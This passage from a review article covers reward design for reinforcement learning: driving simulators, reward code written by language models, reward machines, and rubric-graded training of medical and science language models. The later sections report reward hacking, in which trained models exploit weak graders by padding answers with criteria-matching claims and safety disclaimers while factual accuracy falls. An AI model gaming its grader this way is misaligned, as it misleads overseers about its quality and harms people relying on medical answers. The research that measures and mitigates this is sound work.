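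*CAR-VLA* (2026) isolates the effect of the reward more cleanly. Its model reasons about a scene in words and plans a path. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 88.5 on the NAVSIM v2 benchmark. Training with a basic reward for driving and correctly formatted output raised its progress score from 86.3 to 93.5 but made it worse at avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its overall score fell to 87.2. Adding a reward term for the geometry of the path raised the overall score to 89.7, and adding another for the quality of the reasoning raised it to 90.3.

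CaRL's policy also received a perfect map of its surroundings, including the exact positions of vehicles and pedestrians, which no real car has. *CLEAR* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to end-to-end models, which drive from sensor data. Models trained only by imitation had failed every route of longest6 v2, and reinforcement learning improved them on every measure. This suggests the training method can work without a perfect map, but the experiment did not compare simple and detailed rewards.

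All of these comparisons took place in simulation. For a real car, at least the comfort limits in CaRL's CARLA reward would need to be more realistic. Jaeger's team had no human data on comfort for CARLA's vehicles, so it set wide limits that the policy could easily stay within. Braking counts as uncomfortable only above 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. In nuPlan, where the limits come from recordings of human drivers, the threshold is 4.05 m/s².

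## Reward code written by language models

The designers of driving rewards worked largely by trial and error, as most reward designers do. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards this way, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. In *Eureka*, the expert instead describes the task in words, and a language model writes the reward as a Python program.

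### A loop of writing and training

Their system, Eureka, works in rounds:

1. The language model, GPT-4, receives the task description and the simulator's source code without any existing reward. The code shows which quantities a reward can use.
2. The model writes 16 candidate reward programs.
3. A training program trains a policy with each candidate, and a separate *fitness function* scores how well each policy does the task.
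4. The model receives the best candidate's code and a summary of how each reward term changed during training, then writes 16 new versions.

The summary helps because a low fitness score alone doesn't show which term is at fault. Each task had five searches of five rounds each, for a total of up to 400 candidates.

The Eureka paper reports that Eureka's rewards beat the experts' on 83% of 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, with an average improvement of 52%. The detailed results count 24 of the 29 tasks (also 83%) as equal or better, so the headline figure seems to include ties. The result is still strong, because the experts were the researchers who designed the tasks, and the team kept the training settings that suited the experts' rewards.

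The fitness functions came with the benchmarks. On 20 of the tasks, they recorded only whether the robot had succeeded. People had therefore already specified the goal, and the language model supplied guidance on how to achieve it.

### A bonus for holding the key

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong in generated rewards. Most of their tests used small grid worlds in which the agent sees only the squares near it. In the DoorKey task, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the task itself gives a reward only at the goal. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote a function that could add to this reward at every step. The function had access to the agent's position, the object the agent was carrying and a description of the latest event. It also had a small memory that lasted one episode.

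One of these functions gave 0.2 points for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, each only once. It also gave 0.01 points for every step spent holding the key. In simplified form, that part reads:

```
if carrying_key:
    reward += 0.01
```

Holding the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. In a short training run with this reward function, the agent reached the goal in 29% of episodes.

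The language model's revisions removed the repeated bonus and kept the one-time bonuses, which use the memory:

```
if carrying_key and not memory["key_bonus_paid"]:
    reward += 0.2
    memory["key_bonus_paid"] = True
```

The final version also raised the door bonus to 0.3 and added a penalty for going 60 steps without movement. Full training with this version reached 99% success. The one-time bonuses are not differences in potential, so they could change the best policy, but the agent can no longer collect them indefinitely.

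Wang and colleagues call the original fault *reward flooding*, in which small rewards at every step add up until they outweigh the reward for finishing the task. In a worse case, a reward function gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, like the simulated bicycle of 1998, and succeeded about 5% of the time.

The other common failure was code that assigned the wrong meaning to the simulator's data or commands. For example, action 0 in these grid worlds is "turn left" and action 2 is "move forward", but the language model sometimes treated the numbers as compass directions. Less often, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

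To repair such faults, the team trained a policy for 500 episodes and applied simple tests. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggested flooding. If both were below 0.1, the bonuses were probably too weak. The language model then rewrote its code using the results and any warnings. After up to three revisions, the team trained a new policy for 3,000 episodes with the final function.

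### Generated and hand-written rewards

The table gives average success rates over ten runs. "One-shot" means the first function that the language model wrote, without revision:

| Task | No added reward | One-shot | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8×8 grid) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor (search side rooms for a key) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup (unlock a door, fetch a box) | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
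| LavaGap (cross a room with lava) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms (find a goal in four rooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The refined rewards did far better than the hand-written one on KeyCorridor and slightly worse on DoorKey. The hand-written reward reached 29.2% on KeyCorridor, barely below the one-shot result, which suggests that it was a poor reward for that task. The gap is therefore weak evidence of what a skilled engineer could achieve. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent did best with no added reward. On three harder tasks not shown here, every method stayed below 8%.

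### What produced the gains

Unlike the one-shot condition, the refined condition included both revisions and refinement prompts that listed common mistakes to avoid. Wang and colleagues therefore ran several controls.

When the language model received only the numerical results and a request to improve, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. A version that kept the general list of mistakes but omitted the specific warnings reached 87.6% and 70.7%. Much of the benefit therefore came from advice the model could have had from the start.

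In the strictest comparison, the first prompt contained the full interface description and the same advice as the revision prompts. Each pair of runs also began with the same function:

| Language model | Task | One-shot | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
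| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Making six comparisons makes it more likely that at least one will show an effect by chance, so the team applied a correction that makes each test stricter. None of the six differences was statistically significant after the correction.

The tests had little power to detect a benefit from refinement, so they don't show that it is useless. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement improved four of the ten runs and left six unchanged. When only four pairs differ, the lowest p-value this test can produce is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, and the correction multiplied it by six. The difference could not have been statistically significant, however large the four improvements were.

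Plain search was also competitive with refinement. In one control, the language model wrote three reward functions independently, and the team kept the one that did best in a short training run. This reached 92.3% on DoorKey and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. Another control allowed four calls to the model, two for new functions and two for revisions based only on scores. With Haiku, it reached 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for refinement with warnings. With ten runs each, none of the differences from refinement was statistically clear.

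A further experiment helps explain why such different methods all worked. The team trained policies with every combination of five generated functions and five random seeds. On DoorKey, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success. Relying on a single generated function is therefore risky, and anything that filters out bad ones helps, whether it is a better prompt, a revision or a trial run.

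The 86.7% result on KeyCorridor is also uncertain. A repeat with five runs reached only 55.2%, and refinement with the fuller prompt reached 46.5% with the same language model and the same ten seeds.

### Diagnostics that misfire on running robots

Wang and colleagues also tried the method on two simulated robots, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a one-legged Hopper. These tasks already have a detailed reward for moving forward and have no finish line, so the program recorded a success rate of zero in every episode, along with an average reward of about 2,000 for HalfCheetah. This combination triggered the flooding warning every time, and the language model removed useful terms in response.

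The team replaced the test with one that checks whether the total reward is rising or falling during training. The false warnings stopped, but performance hardly improved. On HalfCheetah, agents scored 2,215 with refinement, 2,190 with one-shot code and 2,287 with a hand-written reward, and these differences are within the normal variation between runs.

Hopper mainly needed more training. With its standard reward and 1,600 training episodes, it scored 882. The original refinement method scored 525 with the same total number of episodes, 600 of which it used to test candidate rewards.

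### Testing rewards before committing to them

A reward can be useful at one stage of training and harmful at another. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, therefore propose treating generated rewards as hypotheses to test during training. Their program copies the partly trained learner once for each candidate reward, trains each copy briefly with that reward, and scores all the copies on the same measure of task performance. If the ranking is unclear or changes when the test is repeated, the program doesn't switch rewards.

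Their main test was a simulated robot arm working with a cabinet. Early in training, the rankings were unstable or favoured a detailed reward that guided the first attempts. Later, a reward closer to the real task consistently ranked first. An arm trained only with that later reward reached a peak score of 0.215 and ended at 0.022. Starting with the detailed reward and then switching gave a peak of 0.389 and a final score of 0.163. The plasma researchers had found something similar by hand. Their strict reward for X-points worked only after training with a more lenient one.

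The tests take computing time. When the single-reward arm received the same amount of extra training, its peak rose to 0.339, but its final score was only 0.019. Extra training can therefore explain much of the higher peak but not the better final score.

The evidence for rewards written by language models is weaker. Switching early raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 with one set of generated candidates and from 0.145 to 0.207 with another. For the second set, the paper reports two different results for a schedule chosen in advance, 0.298 in one table and 0.125 in another. Every method failed on a cube-stacking task, so the results give no useful ranking.

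### From a sentence to a reward machine

A language model can also write a reward machine, whose stages and transitions are easier to inspect than free-form code. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a task description and a picture of the environment. The model wrote the machine, the Python functions that detect its events, and a written instruction for each stage. A second model criticised the drafts, and a person could intervene. On three long grid-world tasks, a standard learner with the generated machine came close to a perfect score, while the same learner without it made no progress.

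The team's record of human corrections shows what the language model missed:

- On UnlockPickup, the machine had no transition for an agent that drops the key after picking it up.
- On KeyCorridor, the rewards were too far apart. A person suggested rewarding the agent for going through doors or entering new rooms.
- In robot-arm tasks, the events were right but the reward sizes were wrong, so the arm grasped the object and never moved it to its destination. A person rescaled the rewards.

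The machine's structure also means that a program could check its rewards. Creus Castanyer and colleagues require that no loop in the machine earns a positive total reward. In the corrected UnlockPickup machine, for instance, picking up the key adds 0.1 and losing it subtracts 0.1, so an agent can't gain reward by repeating the two. They also require the final reward to exceed everything an agent can earn without finishing. They argue that the best policy for the machine is then also best for the original task.

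That conclusion is too strong when training discounts later rewards. The two conditions prevent endless loops but still allow inefficient routes. Suppose finishing earns 1 point, the shortest route takes 20 steps, and an optional waypoint earns 0.1 but adds 5 steps. With γ = 0.99, the detour lowers the value of finishing from 0.82 to 0.78. If the agent reaches the waypoint at step 10, the waypoint adds 0.09, so the detour earns more under the machine, even though the original task rewards only a fast finish.

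A correct reward machine is also useless if the learner can't detect when the machine's events occur. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, compare this to a boss asking for "the *dax*" when the employee doesn't know the word. Their system takes a reward machine as given and learns from labelled examples to recognise its events in raw observations.

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a pretrained model that interprets images. In the team's tests, a language model's reward machine was equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 runs. The other six were malformed, an error that software can often detect. However, the team trained the policies with the expert-written machines, so the success rates do not include the effect of errors in generated ones.

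In one task, a simulated robot had to close a drawer and a window and lock both. It succeeded in 53% of attempts with the image model's labels and 97% with correct labels, because the image model often failed to recognise when the drawer and window were closed. On the other eleven tasks, the two kinds of label gave similar results.

### What an expert can still check

The expert's most important remaining job is to define success. Eureka needs a fitness function, Wang and colleagues' loop uses a success rate, and RHYVE needs a common score for its copies. Each can reproduce flaws in its measure, and searching through hundreds of candidates makes it more likely that one will exploit a flaw. A success rate also leaves out most operational goals. The Turtlebot reached its targets about 95% of the time while turning back and forth, so a search based on success alone would have been unlikely to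 reject its policy.

Reading the code can reveal other mistakes, but only if the expert works through the formulas. One of Eureka's published examples of an improved reward, for a robot hand that rotates an object, includes a term named "angular velocity penalty". For a rotation speed v above 0.5, the reward loses

0.2 × e^(−5(v − 0.5)).

The loss is 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. The term therefore penalises slow rotation just above the threshold and barely penalises fast rotation, the opposite of what its name suggests. The reward may still have trained a good policy, in which case a search that selects only on fitness would keep the term.

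An expert can also score invented runs before any training, as Knox and colleagues did with the parked car. Under the faulty DoorKey function, an agent that picks up the key and carries it for 200 steps earns 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 points. An agent that carries the key for 10 steps, opens the door and gets a full point at the goal earns only 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.55, so the function rewards carrying the key for longer over reaching the goal.

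*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) automates a similar test for programs that reward language models for correct answers, by searching for wrong answers that the programs accept. For example, a program that checks generated code only against visible tests may reward code that doesn't implement the required function.

Checks like these take more effort than generating another candidate. Wang and colleagues estimate that the language-model calls logged for their comparison of three models cost $9.49 in total, but somebody still has to think of cases like the parked car or the agent that never puts down its key, or write a program that can find them.

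## Expert rubrics for training language models in medicine and science

A program can check whether a simulated agent reached its goal or whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct, but it cannot check a reply to a parent whose baby has a fever. A good reply has to be accurate, relevant and clear about how urgent the situation is, and two very different replies can both be good. For such questions, developers have often asked people to choose between pairs of answers and trained a second model to predict their choices. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, note that this method needs many comparisons and that the second model tends to learn superficial features such as length and formatting.

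A rubric instead lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain or avoid. A language model called the *grader* decides which criteria an answer meets. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives three arguments for the method: people can see why an answer received its score, they can control what the policy is rewarded for by choosing the criteria, and models can generate and refine the rubrics as the policy improves.

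### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, which is negative if the criterion describes something to avoid. The grader sets gₖ to 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. In the form that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the reward is

R = [Σ wₖgₖ (positive criteria) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (negative criteria)] / Σ |wₖ| (all criteria).

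Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-month-old with a fever, and the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical care urgently | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 5 | No | 0 |
| Recommends aspirin | −5 | No | 5 |

The answer earns (10 + 0 + 5)/20 = 0.75. If it had also recommended aspirin, which is dangerous for children, it would have earned 0.5, the same as an answer that explains the thermometer but never mentions urgent care. An empty answer earns 0.25 because it doesn't recommend aspirin.

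Most of the studies below train with GRPO, an algorithm that compares answers to the same question. The policy, here a language model, writes a group of answers, often 16. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive score more likely and the others less likely. A criterion that every answer in the group meets, or that none meets, therefore does not affect which answers training favours.

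### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote the rubrics of HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, but language models wrote most of the rubrics that researchers use for training. The two kinds of rubric are easy to confuse because many studies train on model-written rubrics and then report a HealthBench score.

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest of the model-written sets in these studies. It covers about 110,000 questions, and the medical questions average more than 30 criteria each. Several models draft criteria after reading a sample answer and some general principles, and another step merges the drafts. A model then compares two excellent answers and adds harder criteria based on what makes them stand out.

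This procedure can produce odd requirements. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes the rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires a brief, direct statement of the age range. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A physician who answered "mostly between one and four" would fail most of these criteria.

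Model-written rubrics are not always worse, though. Gunjal and Wang's team trained copies of a small model on 3,500 HealthBench questions, using a different set of rubrics for each copy, and tested them on other questions. The model scored 34.8% when trained with physicians' rubrics, 35.9% with rubrics from a language model that could see a reference answer, and 32.0% with model-written rubrics produced without one. Much of the useful expertise was apparently in the reference answers. Physicians can also edit rubrics drafted by a model. *ClinAlign* (2026) found that such edits improved the trained model and reduced reward hacking caused by vague criteria.

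### Gains from rubric training

Gunjal and Wang's team found that rubrics produced better results than a grader that simply gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10. Their best rubric method achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. In that method, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up separate verdicts.

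Li and Zhao's team first fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters on answers that scored well under their rubrics, then used the rubrics as rewards. The model's HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3, compared with 67.2 for GPT-5. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, rose from 38.8 to 58.5, while the version trained by the model's developer scored 51.1. *ConRub-Med* (2026) reports a gain of 17 points on GPQA-Diamond with a smaller model. The science results are more persuasive than the HealthBench result because a multiple-choice score can't be raised by writing longer answers or using phrases that tend to score well with a grader.

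HealthBench scores depend on answer length, which makes them harder to interpret. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) corrects for this by deducting 7.84 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 on the benchmark's hard questions. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters. The model ranked above GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 before the correction and below both after it, with 25.3 points against 41.2 and 32.0.

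### One grader against three judges

Mahmoud and Rezaei's team wanted to separate real improvement from reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions, using model-written rubrics from RubricHub. Some runs used a weak, cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run.

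A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers during the evaluations but had no influence on training. On answers from the original model, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the team identified the criteria that the training grader had begun to credit since the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three judges reject. If the grader newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three judges reject the one with weight 3, the rate is 3/10 = 30%.

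| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of what the model had newly "learned" was wrong according to every judge. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise.

The rate can rise without any new exploitation. If the grader rejects a borderline criterion at one check and wrongly accepts it at the next, the criterion counts as newly credited even if the model has learned nothing. Such accidents make up a larger share of new credits when real improvement slows down. The panel's own scores help show whether the model is still improving. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training grader's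 reward kept rising. The model did improve, but the training reward did not show when it had stopped improving.

HealthBench offers a more independent check, because physicians wrote its criteria and another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers:

| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
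| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak grader, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. (The paper reports a loss of 25%, but it is 19% according to its published scores.) With the strong grader, the model kept nearly all of its gain. Both models still finished well above the original model.

The panel is also a reasonable but imperfect substitute for experts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria in each field, using a measure that gives passes and failures equal weight. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81, the strong grader 80, and the weak grader 76 in medicine and 75 in science. A difference of only four to six points in agreement with experts thus accompanied a very large difference in exploitation. Because training reinforces answers that exploit a grader's errors, the grader's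 average accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it will resist exploitation.

Running three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical, so the team proposed a cheaper signal for when to stop. They put the rubric into the model's instructions, let it write answers, and measured how much less likely those answers would be without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The original medical model already scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric, twice the best score that training with the weak grader achieved without it. The original model could therefore satisfy most of the criteria, but it could not identify which ones applied without the rubric.

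### Three kinds of grading error

The team analysed 53,447 wrong credits and sorted them into three kinds. One criterion in the rubrics asks an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. Invented answers to it illustrate each kind:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36%).** The answer says that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass but leaves out the dilution. The grader accepts one half as the whole.
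- **Treating the implicit as explicit (35%).** The answer says that mild anaemia is a normal result of blood changes in pregnancy. The grader infers the claim about plasma, which the answer never makes.
- **Imprecise matching (29%).** The answer says that pregnancy affects the circulation. The grader accepts it because the topic is right.

The grading instructions required every grader to reject a criterion unless all its parts were met, so clearer wording of this rule is unlikely to be enough. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were almost the same. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related fault called "vacuous credit", in which a grader accepts empty assurances or generic safety advice in place of the required content.

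Rubric writers could prevent some of these errors by splitting compound criteria. But that creates more small items for a model to earn credit for, which can make another problem worse.

### When the grader is right and the rubric is not enough

A strong grader did not ensure better answers. Mahmoud and Rezaei's team compared the original medical model with the one trained by the strong grader, using the same three judges in two ways. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

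| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges without the rubric still had instructions that defined five qualities, emphasized factual correctness, and ranked a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Judges with other instructions might have scored the trained model higher. Even so, a fall of almost a full point in factual correctness is hard to attribute to the judges' preferences.

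One possible reason is that the rubrics mostly reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it could be wrong or off topic.

Suppose a model can add a sentence that has a 30% chance of meeting a criterion worth 5 points and a 20% chance of being false. If no criterion penalizes that falsehood, the sentence raises the score by 1.5 points on average and can never lower it, so the highest-scoring policy is to add it and others like it.

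The trained model behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer.

As answers to a given question met more presence criteria, they tended to contain more incorrect claims, mainly because they made more claims overall. The share of claims that were wrong barely changed. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are correlational, and they did not test whether rebalancing the weights would help.

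On HealthBench questions, where errors and unwanted content carry 22.5% of the weight, the same model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. That fits the explanation, although the difference in questions could also have contributed to the smaller drop.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and Guo's team tried to make rubrics harder to exploit without rewriting them. A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. For example, a model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy "well organised" on thousands of questions. Their method, *rubric dropout*, ignores a random selection of each rubric's criteria, typically 30% or 50%, and makes a new selection at every step. All 16 answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria so that their rewards are comparable.

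The team trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger outside judge. With the full rubric, the largest model's score from the outside judge on HealthBench's hard questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score for the same answers rose to 72%. The table gives the outside judge's scores for that model:

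| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but barely changed the peak. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a much better model than training to the end with dropout. The method is therefore most useful to a team that can't tell when to stop training. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical result slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

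Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because, when the program drops each criterion with probability 0.5, it drops both members of a pair only a quarter of the time. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. Compared with dropping criteria one by one, it raised the outside judge's scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points across the two fields and three model sizes.

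Most settings had only one training run, which makes the smaller effects uncertain. The team ran one medical setting twice, using a mid-sized model and dropping half the criteria. The outside judge gave those runs 26.2 and 23.1, and gave the run without dropout 23.2. The medical gains could therefore be chance, but the 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

### Criteria that must hold together

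*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem in its title to the weighted sum. When a program adds up scores on separate criteria, an answer that misses the one decision that matters can regain the lost points with advice nobody asked for.

The study measured this incentive before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, and recommending a needless, risky test changed it by only 0.3. A harmless paraphrase added 1.1 points, so the effects of the deletion and the risky test are within the noise.

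The proposed remedy, *ProRubric*, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol. A response receives a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit however good the rest of the response is.

One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria, with a total weight of 233, fall into four groups: recognising the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). If an answer misses one criterion of weight 10 in the emergency group, it loses 4% of the reward (10/233) under the weighted sum, but 25% (59/233) under ProRubric. ProRubric still adds the group scores together, so an answer that presents the accident as harmless could in principle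 earn the other 75%.

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from RubricHub and measured two things. *Coverage* is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on criteria specific to each question. *Appropriateness* uses a separate set of HealthBench criteria on which physicians had reached consensus, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both:

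| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. Changing how the criteria were combined recovered between a third and two fifths of the loss. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum wrote 10,890 characters and failed both physicians' criteria, while the ProRubric model met both in 5,277 characters.

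In medicine, asking the grader for one overall mark produced this result just as well as ProRubric's more elaborate design. Gunjal and Wang's team had already found the single overall mark to be the best method. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

The study presents its explanation as an alternative to that of Mahmoud and colleagues, who blamed missing criteria, but another of its experiments supports both. Adding one criterion to each rubric, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. Coverage did not fall in either case. Some improvement was expected, since the new criterion closely resembles what the appropriateness score measures. Still, the results show that a missing criterion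 and a poor way of combining the others can each make answers less appropriate.

Every version of the reward that let the model learn much left appropriateness below the original model's 54.1. But appropriateness fell only on certain kinds of question. Training a model on writing tasks with the weighted sum raised a similar measure of appropriateness by 16 points, and judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model.

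The best medical result came from using rubrics without reinforcement learning. Li and Zhao's team had released a set of answers, each the highest-scoring of six on its rubric, and the ProRubric team fine-tuned the same small model to imitate them. The model's appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its HealthBench score matched ProRubric's. But its GPQA-Diamond score fell from 41.1 to 36.0, whereas training with either rubric reward had raised it. Because the rubric only selected among finished answers, the model could not search for new ways to raise the grader's score.

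## Whether detailed specifications make trained systems trustworthy

A trained system is trustworthy if the people who rely on it have good reason to expect it to do what they intended, including in untested situations. The table compares the eight cases on this point.

| Case | Whose knowledge, in what form | Goal or method | How people checked compliance | What still went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
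| Navigation robot | Engineers: three short rules | Both: bans on habits that waste time | Violation counts, network verifier | 22 of 60 networks could still turn back and forth |
| Ordered robot tasks | Engineers: logical formulas, reward machines | Goal, often with added subgoals | Automata that track each run | Wrong assumptions left a shield with no permitted action |
| Plasma shaping | Physicists and control engineers: targets, tolerances, limits | Mostly goal | Measurements on the real device | Policies lost accuracy outside the simulator |
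| Cooling plants | Facility managers and engineers: limits, switching rules | Both | Predictions before each action, then sensors | Some early limits contradicted one another |
| Car racing | Developers and stewards: eight reward terms | Mostly goal | Test races with human judges | The cars still received penalties for contact |
| Automated driving | Researchers: reward terms, rules for ending episodes | Both | Simulated benchmarks | A detailed reward taught cars to stand still |
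| Model-written rewards | People define success, a language model writes code | Mostly method | Success rates | An agent collected points for holding a key |
| Medical and science answers | Physicians or language models: weighted criteria | Goal | Language-model graders and judges | Scores rose while factual accuracy fell |

These failures need different remedies. The navigation robot and the racing car sometimes broke rules their developers had written down, which a proof could in principle rule out. The agent that held on to its key and the medical model that wrote longer, less accurate answers behaved as their rewards encouraged, so a correct proof that they maximised those rewards would not have helped. No controller could have satisfied the cooling managers' limits where they contradicted one another.

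More detail did not make a specification easier to check. The racing reward had more terms than the navigation robot had rules, but its developers still needed human judges.

### Rules that people can read and prove

People can discuss a written rule before the system runs and change it if it turns out to be wrong, but they can't do the same with a network's weights. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a paper on public policy for reinforcement learning, treats reward hacking as a reminder that designers should be specific about how an outcome should be achieved. On this view, guidance about methods is valuable even if it doesn't speed up learning, because it rules out ways of reaching the goal that people would reject.

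The most ambitious version of the argument is that developers should prove that a system meets its specification. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods with three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
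- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that other people can check.

For the office delivery robot, the world model might contain the floor plan, the chance that a wheel slips and the ways people walk. The specification might require the robot to reach the door within sixty steps in at least 99% of deliveries. The verifier would have to show that the trained policy meets this requirement in the world model. Operational goals can qualify as safety specifications because Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, not in the narrower formal sense.

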